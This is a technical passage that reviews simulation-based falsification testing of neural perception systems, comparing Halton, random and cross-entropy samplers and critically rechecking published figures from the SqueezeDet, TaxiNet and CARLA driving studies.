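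The fourth sampler uses the cross-entropy method, which moves later tests towards the places where earlier ones failed. Dreossi and colleagues describe it in two sentences. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, give more detail about the version in a later toolkit from the same group, which cuts the range of each parameter into equal buckets. A typical procedure with buckets runs like this:

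1. Give every bucket the same probability. With five buckets for brightness, each has 0.2.
2. For each parameter, draw a bucket according to these probabilities and then a random value inside it. Render the picture and run the detector.
3. After a batch of tests, look only at the failures. Suppose ten tests failed, and their brightness values fell into the five buckets six, two, one, one and zero times. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.
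4. Move the probabilities towards these shares and draw the next batch.

The name "cross-entropy" comes from the fourth step. The cross-entropy between the observed shares $q_j$ and the sampler's probabilities $p_j$ is $-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j$. It is 1.61 when the probabilities are equal and reaches its minimum, 1.09, when they match the shares. A sampler that matched the shares exactly would never test the brightest bucket again, so implementations usually move only part of the way. Adding 80% of each old probability to 20% of the observed share gives 0.28, 0.20, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.16.

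This version treats each parameter separately, so it can miss patterns that involve combinations of parameters. If half of the failures are dark pictures with near cars and the other half are bright pictures with far cars, then dark, bright, near and far each appear in half of the failures. The probabilities stay equal, and the sampler doesn't favor the combinations that fail.

When a sampler that uses earlier results does learn from them, the failures it finds tend to resemble one another. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which describes the toolkit, recommends samplers that ignore earlier results to collect varied counterexamples, and samplers that use them to collect similar ones quickly. Viswanadha and colleagues later added a bonus for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. The modified sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy, but they were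 more varied.

### Counts and times that disagree

Dreossi and colleagues report the number of failures in 10,000 iterations for three of the samplers, and for a fourth run that they narrowed to the places where earlier pictures had failed. Elsewhere in the paper they report the average time to find one counterexample. The last column is that time divided by the number of tests per failure, which assumes that both sets of figures describe the same procedure.

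| Sampler | Failures in 10,000 tests | Time per failure | Implied time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 103 | 30 s | 0.31 s |
| Halton | 287 | 92 s | 2.6 s |
| Uniform with minimum distance | 96 | 55 s | 0.53 s |
| Narrowed by earlier failures | 329 | not reported | |

Halton sampling found nearly three times as many counterexamples per test as uniform sampling, but took three times as long to find each one. Both results can be true only if a Halton test takes more than eight times as long as a uniform one. However, rendering the picture and running the detector take the same time with either method, and computing a Halton point takes a tiny fraction of a second.

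The paper attributes the longer time to the extra iterations needed to produce a more diverse set. If every test takes 0.31 seconds, Halton sampling's rate of one failure every 92 seconds is about 34 failures in 10,000 tests, compared with 287 in the other experiment.

Chance does not explain the difference of 184 between the counts. A random count of about 103 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 14. Spacing samples evenly doesn't raise the average number of failures. It usually makes the count vary less, but this advantage shrinks when the failures depend on many parameters.

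Owen (2017), in *A randomized Halton algorithm in R*, measured this for Halton points with randomly permuted digits by estimating the probabilities of events that depend equally on all the coordinates. The advantage over random points had almost disappeared by ten dimensions for an event with a probability of 16%, and it shrank quickly as dimensions were added for one with a probability of 0.1%. The failures here occur in roughly 1% of tests in 14 dimensions, so their probability lies between those of the two events. Owen's results give no reason to expect a count three times too high.

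### Correlated coordinates in large bases

Plain Halton points have a known defect in a space with this many dimensions. Fourteen axes need the first fourteen primes as bases, the last two of which are 41 and 43. Two large bases that are close together, like 17 and 19 in the first section, produce coordinates that rise together. In these two coordinates, the first 40 points are (1/41, 1/43), (2/41, 2/43) and so on, which all lie on one line near the diagonal of the square. The first coordinate then drops back to near 0, the second does the same two tests later, and the next points form a line right beside the first line.

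Suppose a network fails whenever the first of these coordinates is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second is between 0.6 and 0.9, a region that covers 9% of the square. The first Halton point in this region is number 296. By then, random sampling would have found about 27 failures.

Many published plots show such stripes. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) shows them in the first 100 points for bases 29 and 31, and *An improved Halton sequence for implementation in quasi-Monte Carlo methods* (2024) shows them in the first 500 points for bases 101 and 103. According to the 2024 paper, pairs of primes that differ by two usually make the problem worse. The first fourteen primes include several such pairs, such as 29 and 31, and 41 and 43.

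Permuting the digits, which Braaten and Weller proposed in 1979, breaks up the stripes, whereas a random shift only moves them elsewhere in the square, as Owen points out. Another remedy is to use only every nth point of the sequence, a variant that *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) credits to Kocis and Whiten. Dreossi and colleagues don't mention permuting the digits or specify which base each parameter had, so the most important parameters may have had large bases.

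Stripes can make a sampler miss a failure region or hit it too often, but 10,000 tests are enough to fill them in, at least for two coordinates at a time. If the first axis is cut into 41 slices and the second into 43, any 1,763 consecutive Halton points put exactly one point in each of the 1,763 cells, so every cell has five or six points after 10,000 tests. Suppose the network fails in a square of side 0.1, which should produce about 100 failures. The square touches at most 36 cells, which contain at most 216 points, so no position of the square gives 287 failures.

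This argument doesn't cover thin slanted regions or failures that depend on three of the late coordinates together, because bases 37, 41 and 43 make 65,231 cells, far more than there are tests. For these cases, only a rough estimate is possible. Consecutive tests take small steps along all three axes, so failures would come in bunches. If the bunches were independent and contained $m$ failures each, the standard deviation of a count of about 100 would be $\sqrt{100m}$. For 287 to lie within two standard deviations of 100, each bunch would need almost 90 failures in a row, which is two full passes along the axis with base 43. Correlated coordinates are therefore an unlikely explanation, but they can't be ruled out without the actual points.

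### Backgrounds, car models and differences in set-up

A Halton coordinate is a number between 0 and 1, which the sampler must convert to one of 35 backgrounds. If it multiplies by 35 and rounds down, each background gets nearly the same number of the 10,000 tests. Other conversions could favour some backgrounds, which matters because some are harder than others. The three most common backgrounds among the failures were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of detail that leads to false boxes.

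An invented example shows how large the effect could be. If the detector failed on 5% of pictures with five hard backgrounds and on 0.35% of pictures with the other thirty, uniform sampling would find about 101 failures in 10,000 tests. A sampler that took half of its pictures from the hard backgrounds would find about 268 in the same number of tests.

The retraining results make this less likely. Dreossi and colleagues trained one copy of SqueezeDet on failures from the Halton sampler and tested it on failures from the uniform sampler. Its precision on those rose by 17.5 points, compared with 15.6 points on new Halton failures. A detector that had seen only a few backgrounds would probably not improve so much on pictures from all 35. However, these pictures may not come from the same run as the count of 287.

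The samplers also seem to have differed in more than their choice of points. The minimum distance of 0.5 should make almost no difference to uniform sampling, which agrees with the counts of 96 and 103. Two pictures can be closer than 0.5 only if they share their background and all their car models. With three cars, there are more than 1.6 million combinations of background and models. Even if every picture had a single car, only about four pairs among 96 counterexamples would share both background and model by chance.

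Yet finding a counterexample with the rule took nearly twice as long as with plain uniform sampling. The original detector also did better on the rule's counterexamples, with an average precision of 0.74, compared with 0.62 on those from uniform sampling. Either the rule worked differently from its description, or the study drew from far fewer backgrounds and models than the generator offers, or something else changed between the runs.

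The uniform sampler's count of 103 failures in 10,000 tests, or 1.0%, may be too low. Before any retraining, SqueezeDet had an average recall of 0.9843 on 750 random test pictures. Pictures that pass always have a recall of 1, so the failing pictures must account for the whole shortfall of 0.0157. Failures from the uniform sampler have an average recall of 0.743, or 0.257 below 1, so about 6% of the test pictures would have to fail. The same calculation with precision gives about 4%. Even if the detector found no car in any failing picture, 1.6% of the test pictures would have to fail. If the true rate is 4 to 6%, the Halton count is also too low.

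The paper therefore only partly explains the gap between 103 and 287 failures. The gap is too large for chance, and stripes between two coordinates are too weak to cause it. The treatment of backgrounds could still be the cause, as could other differences between the runs, which the mismatches above make more plausible. These figures are not good evidence that low-discrepancy points find three times as many failures.

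At the paper's reported 0.31 seconds per test, it would take about nine hours to repeat the experiment with five random seeds and five scrambled Halton sequences, running 10,000 tests for each on the same trained detector. The spread across each method's five runs would show how much its count varies.

### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues record each counterexample, with the parameters that produced it, as a row in what they call an error table. Each column is a feature. Some features are parameters that the sampler sets, such as brightness, and others are descriptions that the user adds, such as a car's colour or whether it faces the camera. VERIFAI later used error tables too.

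For ordered features, such as position or brightness, Dreossi and colleagues find the direction in which the counterexamples are most spread out. This direction, the first principal component, has one weight per feature, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. For 500 counterexamples, the largest weights were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. They conclude that the detector "is not robust to changes in these ordered features."

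This reading contradicts their own explanation of the method a few paragraphs earlier, which describes features with large weights as "don't cares", meaning that the detector fails whatever their value, and features with small weights as the ones to which it is sensitive. The earlier explanation is closer to the truth. Suppose a network fails on every picture with a brightness below 0.2, wherever the car is. The failures then spread over the whole range of positions but only a fifth of the range of brightness. The first component therefore points almost entirely along position, which has nothing to do with the failure, and brightness, which causes it, has a weight near zero.

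A second analysis, of counterexamples from uniform sampling, gave weights of 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. The authors infer from these that changes to the image matter more than the arrangement of the cars. The weights don't support this, whether large or small values mark weaknesses. The largest weight is for the position of the first car, and most of the parameters with small weights are positions too.

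Comparing the failures with all the tests would avoid the ambiguity. In the example, the positions of the failing pictures vary exactly as much as those of all pictures, but the variance of their brightness is only 4% of that of all pictures. A tester who has also stored the passing tests can compute the failure rate in each band of brightness.

For features without an order, such as the car model, the analysis counts which combinations occur together most often. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size (there are 1,260 pairs of one background and one car model), so the tester has to limit how large they can be. Among the same 500 counterexamples, the combination of a forest road, one white car seen from behind, and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. The paper's explanation is that the model doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

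Thirteen out of 500 is weak evidence for that. The paper doesn't report how often the combination appears among all pictures, including the ones that passed. If a fifth of the roads are forest roads, a fifth of the cars are white and half are seen from behind, it would appear in roughly 2% of pictures, or about ten of any 500. Thirteen is only about one standard deviation higher. The analysis also picked the most frequent of a great many combinations, which will usually look unusually common even by chance. The table doesn't record which car the detector missed, or whether it missed any, since a false box also makes a picture a counterexample.

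Even so, a crude table can help a sampler. Dreossi and colleagues used theirs to narrow the parameter space, after finding that a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat were the most common models among the failures. The next 10,000 tests gave 329 failures, about three times as many as uniform sampling found. An increase is unsurprising because this sampler uses earlier results. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the backgrounds, car models and continuous parameters, so it isn't clear which part of the table helped.

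### Retraining on the failures

The original SqueezeDet model had trained on 1,500 random pictures from the generator. For each sampler, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing. They trained a new model on each enlarged set and tested it on five sets of counterexamples, one from each sampler and one with a mixture of all four. The baseline was standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training pictures. All results are averages over five experiments.

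The table gives the average gain over the original model, in percentage points. The last column gives the recall gains recomputed from the paper's detailed results.

| Pictures added to the training set | Precision | Recall, as reported | Recall, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 4.91 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Uniform random failures | 14.43 | 14.56 | 14.57 |
| Halton failures | 16.05 | 14.57 | 13.32 |
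| Cross-entropy failures | 16.11 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| Failures with minimum distance | 14.95 | 14.26 | 14.26 |

Adding failures to the training set improves precision by about ten points more than standard augmentation does. The comparison somewhat favours the failures, since every test set consists of failures from the same generator, but the difference is still large.

The difference between Halton and uniform sampling is small. Dreossi and colleagues write that the low-discrepancy method tends to be better on average in both precision and recall, which they attribute to the greater diversity of its pictures. Their reported figures put Halton ahead by 1.6 points in precision and 0.01 in recall. But the recall gain reported for Halton, 14.57, doesn't match the detailed results, which give 13.32. Uniform sampling's recall gain, correctly rounded, is 14.57, so that figure may have been entered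 for Halton by mistake. With 13.32, Halton is still 1.6 points ahead in precision but 1.3 points behind in recall.

The paper doesn't report the spread over the five experiments, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. Like the first experiment, it added 750 failures from uniform sampling to the same number of training pictures and tested the new model on failures from the same sampler. Precision rose by 10.4 points, compared with 14.7 in the first experiment. These two nearly identical experiments differ by about four points, more than twice the gap between Halton and uniform sampling. Their starting precision also differed (0.70 and 0.62), so part of the four points may come from easier test pictures. The two samplers therefore seem about equally good for retraining. If the reported times are right, though, 1,500 counterexamples took 38 hours with Halton and 12.5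 with uniform sampling.

Cross-entropy sampling stands out for its low recall gain. The failures it found were the hardest for the original model, which had a precision of 0.37 on them. Training on them raised recall by 21 points on other cross-entropy failures but by only 2 to 4 points on the other test sets. This would be expected if the sampler had collected many similar pictures.

The error table also supplied pictures for training. With only 250 of them, a new model did about as well as the one trained on 750 uniform failures, with a precision of 0.749 and a recall of 0.866 on uniform failures, against 0.763 and 0.867. The paper credits the table, but a few hundred failures seem to be enough wherever they come from. In the second experiment, which used uniform sampling without a table, adding about 255 failures gave a precision of 0.820 and a recall of 0.922, and adding 750 gave 0.800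 and 0.915.

That second experiment repeated the cycle of finding failures and retraining. Accuracy on the original test pictures didn't fall, whereas it did in the attempt to repair the cow network with a new training loss. Collecting the failures took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the authors stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe the growing effort as an informal measure of increasing assurance.

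The assurance covers only the generator's 35 roads and 36 cars. The model also lost some of its earlier improvement in the third cycle of retraining. Precision on the first cycle's failures fell from 0.86 for the best model after two cycles to between 0.71 and 0.84 for the four models from the third cycle, which were trained on different numbers of failures. Every training and test picture was synthetic, so the study doesn't show whether SqueezeDet improved on photographs of real traffic.

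A follow-up, *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019), no longer uses low-discrepancy sampling as its main method. Its renderer can calculate how a small change in an object's pose would change the network's error, and the method uses this information to find failures. Random and Halton sampling are only baselines, with five samples per picture in each of two ranges of rotation, and are described as inefficient. With only five samples, the evenness of a Halton sequence makes little difference.

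## TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft along a runway

The SqueezeDet study tested single pictures, so it doesn't show whether a vehicle would drive any better after the retraining. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested and retrained a network as part of the vehicle it controls, an aircraft on the ground. The network, TaxiNet, is a prototype that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and did not intend to deploy.

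### The aircraft and its safety property

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each picture, the network estimates the cross-track error (the plane's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the plane's direction and the runway's). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the steering rule for a simplified version of the system. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated cross-track error minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. If the network always estimates the plane's position as 2 metres too far right but estimates its heading correctly, the plane settles 2 metres left of the centreline, because both estimated errors, and therefore the steering angle, are zero there.

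Boeing's requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In many of the tests the plane started up to 8 metres away from it, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the property. Within 10 seconds the plane has to come within 1.5 metres, and it has to stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. In metric temporal logic, a close relative of the language in the braking study, this is

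$$\lozenge_{[0,10]}\,\square\,(\text{CTE} \le 1.5),$$

where CTE is the size of the cross-track error, $\lozenge_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds" and $\square$ means "from then on".

As in the braking study, "from then on" takes the smallest margin, and "at some moment" takes the largest value over the possible starting moments. Starting later leaves fewer moments to count, which can't lower the smallest margin, so starting at second 10 always gives the largest value. The score is therefore 1.5 minus the largest deviation in metres between second 10 and second 30. A plane whose largest deviation in that time is 1.1 metres scores 0.4, and one whose largest deviation is 31.5 metres scores −30.

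### Scenic and VerifAI

The tests ran in VerifAI, the toolkit that came out of the earlier work on SqueezeDet. It repeats the same steps for each test:

1. A program in the language Scenic describes the scenes that can occur.
2. A sampler picks one of them, as a point in the parameter space.
3. The simulator sets up the scene and runs the system in it. For TaxiNet this was X-Plane, a flight simulator that draws the camera pictures and computes the plane's motion.
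4. A monitor computes the score from the recorded run.
5. The error table stores the point and its score, and some samplers use the scores to choose the next point.

Scenic is a Python-like language in which a program describes a range of scenes and their probabilities. Each script has an "ego" object that represents the scenario's point of view (*David vs. Goliath*, 2025). In the TaxiNet program, the line `ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd` places the plane at a random sideways position between −8 and 8 metres and at a distance `rd` along the runway. Another line draws `rd` at random.

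VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence as passive samplers, meaning that they ignore earlier scores. It lists cross-entropy, Bayesian optimisation (the Gaussian-process search described earlier) and simulated annealing as active samplers, although Dreossi and colleagues classed simulated annealing as passive in their 2019 paper on the toolkit. Switching between samplers is easy, as VerifAI's *Basic Usage* shows by setting up a random, a Halton and a cross-entropy sampler on the same parameter space with one line of code each.

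At first a Scenic program fixed all the probabilities, so an active sampler had nothing to adjust. Fremont and colleagues added parameters set by an outside sampler. A program can now, for example, draw the colours of two cars at random while Bayesian optimisation chooses the distance between them.

The loop also works without a camera. Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. They also used the search to find training settings with which a simulated car learned to climb a steep hill, by reversing the sign of a score so that successes counted as failures.

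Scenic and VerifAI are still in use. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists releases of both from May 2026. *David vs. Goliath* compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic scripts, and *ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark for self-driving cars.

### Four thousand random runs

The parameter space for TaxiNet has six dimensions:

| Quantity | Range in the Scenic program |
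|---|---|
| Sideways starting position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting direction | up to 30° off the runway's direction |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25 to 100% |

Rainy runs used only the cloud types that can bring rain. Fremont and colleagues chose the starting ranges so that the plane could always reach the centreline in time. At first they also varied the position and look of a tyre mark on the runway, but they removed the mark after finding that its effect was negligible.

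The runs were drawn at random from this program, not with the Halton sampler. According to the longer version of the paper, TaxiNet satisfied the property in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs. The plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

The 44.8% figure has a margin of sampling error of about ±1.5 percentage points. It also depends on the probabilities in the program, where 6 am is as likely as noon.

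Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not look for gaps in the training set. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated everything. The results were qualitatively the same, and all the published numbers come from the copy.

### From patterns to causes

Because there were only six dimensions, plotting the score against one quantity at a time was enough to find most of the problems. This error table included passing runs as well as failures, so the plots don't have the ambiguity of the SqueezeDet analysis, which used only failures.

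Nearly all late-morning runs passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed, which the paper attributes to dim light. Starting position mattered only between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where planes veered off it, with typical scores around −30. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where neither the centreline nor the edge markings are visible in the simulated pictures.

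That stretch covers 7.5% of the starting distances. If every run that began there left the runway, they would account for most of the 9.1%. The weak stretch probably begins before the intersection because the plane moves during the run. At 5 metres per second, the speed in the benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, a plane starting at 1,350 metres reaches the intersection after 20 seconds.

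The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Brightness alone could not be the reason, since the network did very well at noon. The clear-sky curve was also irregular and based on few runs. If clear skies never come with rain, only one run in nine had a clear sky, or about 18 runs for each half hour of the day.

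Fremont and colleagues compared pictures from different times of day and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. The team tested the shadow's effect with a second Scenic program that used a clear sky and a fixed plane position, varying only the time of day. This time they used the Halton sampler, to spread a small number of tests evenly over the day. They ran the experiment once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane.

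The score fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the experiment with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared in the experiment without them. Nothing else differed between the two experiments, so the shadows must have caused the fluctuations.

A low-discrepancy sequence suits a one-dimensional test like this. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but suppose it was 64. The first 64 van der Corput points leave no gap longer than about 11 minutes in a 12-hour day, whereas the longest gap among 64 random times is typically over 50 minutes. Random sampling could therefore miss a shadow that misled the network for only half an hour.

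Some runs failed even at good times and places, often because the plane started at a steep angle or far from the centreline. To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the same perfect substitute as in the braking study, and repeated the failing runs. All of them passed, which shows that the controller works when it has correct information. A better network may not be the only possible repair, because a controller that disregarded sudden jumps in the estimates might also have got through some of the bad stretches.

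### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on pictures from the Scenic program they had used for testing, taking one picture from each sampled scene. They kept the training and validation sets the same size as the original ones and again tested the networks on about 4,000 runs. In three further experiments, they continued training the network trained on random scenes after adding 20% more pictures.

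| Training pictures | Broke the property | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 44.8% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 18% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes from the test program | 17% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes, concentrated on weak stretches | 14% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, plus 20% more of the same | 15% | not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from a learned failure distribution | 18% | not given |
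| Random scenes, plus 20% from the intersection | 27% | not given |

Most of the improvement came from the first change, from 44.8% to 18%, because the new pictures covered the times, weather and positions used in the tests. The sets were the same size, so more data can't explain it. With the Halton scenes, performance became consistent over the whole day and for each cloud type, so the failures in the early morning and under afternoon shadows disappeared.

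It is less clear whether the Halton scenes were better than random ones. The difference between 17% and 18% is within sampling error for 4,000 runs. The difference in runway exits, about 24 runs (0.6%) against about 156 (3.9%), is too large to be sampling error. But there was only one network of each kind, and two networks trained on equally good pictures can still handle a few difficult scenes differently. In the SqueezeDet study, Halton failures and uniform failures were about equally useful for retraining. Training each TaxiNet variant five times would show whether the drop in runway exits was due to the sampler.

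Even the network trained on Halton scenes handled the intersection badly. For the fourth row of the table, Fremont and colleagues changed the probabilities of the starting distance in the Scenic program. The share of pictures from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which contains the intersection, rose from 20% to 50%. The share from the first 400 metres rose from 20% to 35%, and the share from the rest of the runway fell from 60% to 15%. The plane then rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it typically strayed by several metres. On the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the two trained on evenly distributed scenes.

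Cross-entropy sampling found the same weak stretches without anyone reading a plot. The sampler started with 10% of its probability on each 200-metre stretch of starting distances. After about 1,200 runs with the network trained on random scenes, it had 79% on distances between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% on 1,200 to 1,400, and 5% on the first 200 metres. The search took fewer runs than the original map.

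The last three rows are from the appendix of the longer version. Adding 20% more random scenes reduced failures from 18% to 15%. Adding the same number of pictures from the learned failure distribution gave no improvement, and adding intersection pictures made the network much worse. By contrast, SqueezeDet's accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't fall after training on its failures. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that SqueezeDet's failures still showed the cars it had missed, while the intersection pictures lack the markings that reveal the plane's position. A network trained heavily on intersection pictures may learn to rely on other cues that mislead it elsewhere.

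Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They ran the cycle of testing, diagnosis and retraining only once. All their runs used one simulated runway, so a network that passes there could still fail at another airport.

### Later work on runway networks

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examined how much TaxiNet depends on light, using pictures from Boeing. They divided the plane's position and heading into a few classes. TaxiNet identified the heading class correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network placed 499 dark pictures in the correct class and 621 in a class with the right position but the wrong heading.

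For each lighting condition and each class, the analysis measures how often the network gave each answer and treats these shares as probabilities. It then combines them with a simple model of the controller and the plane to calculate the chance that the plane strays too far from the centreline, without simulating runs. The table shows this chance for two consecutive periods of 20 time steps, given at least a 90% probability that the starting position is as stated.

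| Lighting in the two periods | Start on the centreline, pointing straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled row, which combines all the pictures, gives 30.7%. That is ten times too high for a plane taxiing in good light and little more than half the figure for one taxiing in the dark.

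The calculation draws the network's error independently at every time step. However, a shadow or an intersection stays in view for many pictures and can cause errors that steer the plane the same way each time. Simulated runs include this effect, but the calculation includes it only if the tester treats such conditions as separate scenarios. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the same steering task to a robot with a camera and MobileNetV2, a newer, compact network.

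Other researchers try to prove that the plane stays on the runway. Since no formula describes a camera, they replace it with a second network that generates an image for any given position and heading. This is often a GAN (generative adversarial network), which also takes a few random numbers as input to vary the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind by Arjomandbigdeli and Bak. It combines the image generator and the taxiing controller into one network whose four inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two of the random numbers. The competing programs have to prove that the network's output stays close to that of a simple linear model. With only four inputs, a tester could also sample the combined network densely for counterexamples before attempting the proof.

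Akinwande and colleagues point out that a GAN's random inputs have no direct physical meaning, so it's unclear which lighting or weather a proof over a range of them covers. A proof for the taxiing plane would include the afternoon shadow only if the generator could produce it. They propose a picture generator that also takes physical quantities, such as lighting, as inputs. On taxiing pictures kept out of training, it scored 0.904 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.849 for a GAN of the same size.

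The TaxiNet experiment tested only picture quality, and the proofs were run on a braking car instead. The procedure starts with uniform random sampling, which finds most of the failing runs with little compute, and attempts a proof only where sampling found no failure. In the greyscale version, 3,464 of the 10,000 cells of starting conditions contained a confirmed failure, and the proofs covered the other 6,536. The whole procedure took 1,043 GPU-hours.

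Most recent runway work concerns landing. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) retrains a network that lands drones, using a simulator with adjustable landscape, weather and lighting. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images for such networks, notes that earlier landing studies typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe in detail the conditions their data cover.

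*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does state its conditions. The aircraft must be inside an approach cone defined by six parameters, the runway must be fully visible, and the flight must take place in clear daylight without fog. The study also assigns whole runways to either training or testing, so a network can't pass by memorising a runway. The TaxiNet study lacked this check. The visibility condition would exclude TaxiNet's intersection, but the daylight condition would not exclude its shadow failures, which occurred on cloudless afternoons.

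## Driving scenarios in simulation and on a test track

TaxiNet's runway had no other traffic, but a car on a public road meets drivers and pedestrians who are also moving. One test point therefore has to describe a whole scenario: the road, the weather and what each of the other road users does. A simulated drive can also take several minutes, compared with about a third of a second for one picture in the SqueezeDet study. A tester who has time for only a few hundred drives has more reason to choose the scenarios carefully.

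### Weather and light in CARLA

Ferree (2021), in *Automated Scenario Generation Using Halton Sequences*, compared 800 Halton scenarios with 800 pseudo-random ones on a complete driving network, Learning by Cheating. The network drives a car in CARLA, an open-source simulator, using only a forward-facing camera. Its developers trained an agent that knew the true positions of all other road users, then trained the camera network to imitate that agent.

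Ferree varied ten settings along a route: cloud cover, fog density, the distance at which the fog starts, how close it stays to the ground, rain, standing water, road wetness, wind, and the sun's compass direction and height. Each drive received a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that covers 80% of the route, hits another car and runs a red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Ferree set no pass mark, so the results are average scores and trends instead of counts of failures.

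In an early attempt to break up the stripes that appear in a Halton sequence with large bases, Ferree used only every 1,001st point. The rain setting then stayed between 63.65 and 72.71 on its scale of 0 to 100 in every scenario, and two other settings also covered only part of their range. The thesis doesn't explain why, but it happened because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, and the three affected settings have 7, 11 and 13 as their bases. Adding a multiple of 11 to a number leaves its last digit in base 11 unchanged, and after the digits are reversed, that digit decides which eleventh of the range the point falls in. All the rain values therefore fell between 7/11 and 8/11 of the range, or 63.64 and 72.73. A step that has no factor in common with any of the bases avoids this problem.

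For the final set, Ferree skipped the first 20 points, used every point after that, and scrambled the digits. To measure coverage, Ferree rescaled all the settings to run from 0 to 1, pooled the values from 100 scenarios into one histogram, and computed the variance of the bar heights. The variance was 4.22 for the Halton set and 174.7 for the pseudo-random set. Ferree also compared the average of each setting over all 800 scenarios with the middle of its range. The Halton averages were off by at most 0.29% of half the range. The largest pseudo-random error was in the sun's height, which was off by 4.24%, towards night. About one random set in three would have at least one of its ten averages this far off by chance.

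Both measures treat the settings one at a time, so points that all lay on the diagonal of the box could still do well on them. Ferree plotted only a few pairs of settings, and in those plots the Halton points looked more even.

| 800 scenarios each | Halton | Pseudo-random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean driving score | 9.36 | 8.79 |
| Scenarios until the mean was within 5% of its final value | 381 | 673 |
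| Variance of the first 10 scores | 910.8 | 15.7 |
| Variance of all 800 scores | 227.8 | 180.0 |

After 800 drives, both sets showed the network failing under the same conditions. Scores dropped sharply once the sun was below the horizon and declined more gradually as the fog thickened. No drive in either set with a fog density over 80 scored above 15. Clouds and wind made no visible difference. The Halton set's trend for the sun's height had roughly its final shape after 50 drives. At both 50 and 100 drives, the pseudo-random set's trend still showed the car driving worse as the sun rose, the opposite of the final trend. The two trends agreed by 400 drives.

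Ferree concludes that Halton sequences are the better choice, but the evidence for this is weak because there was only one run of each kind. The usual formula for independent tests gives each mean a standard error of about 0.5, so the gap of 0.57 between the means could easily be chance. The settling times are also noisy. A rough calculation suggests that, with scores this variable, about a quarter of purely random runs would settle by test 381 and about one in fifteen would take 673 tests or longer.

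The Halton set's higher variance does not show that it was more diverse, contrary to Ferree's argument. Both sets sample the same box, so both variances estimate the same number, and a more even sample should give a closer estimate, not a higher one. One score near 100 and nine near 5 would produce a variance of about 910.8 in ten drives.

Repeating identical drives also changed the results. Ferree ran one set of 50 scenarios four times, and the mean scores were 9.25, 7.02, 7.91 and 7.20. One scenario scored 89.40, 2.93, 33.32 and 2.95, which accounts for most of the difference between the first two runs. The simulated traffic varies between runs regardless of how the test points are chosen. Only five of the 50 scenarios scored above 15 in any run, so a trend line through 50 drives depends on a few of them.

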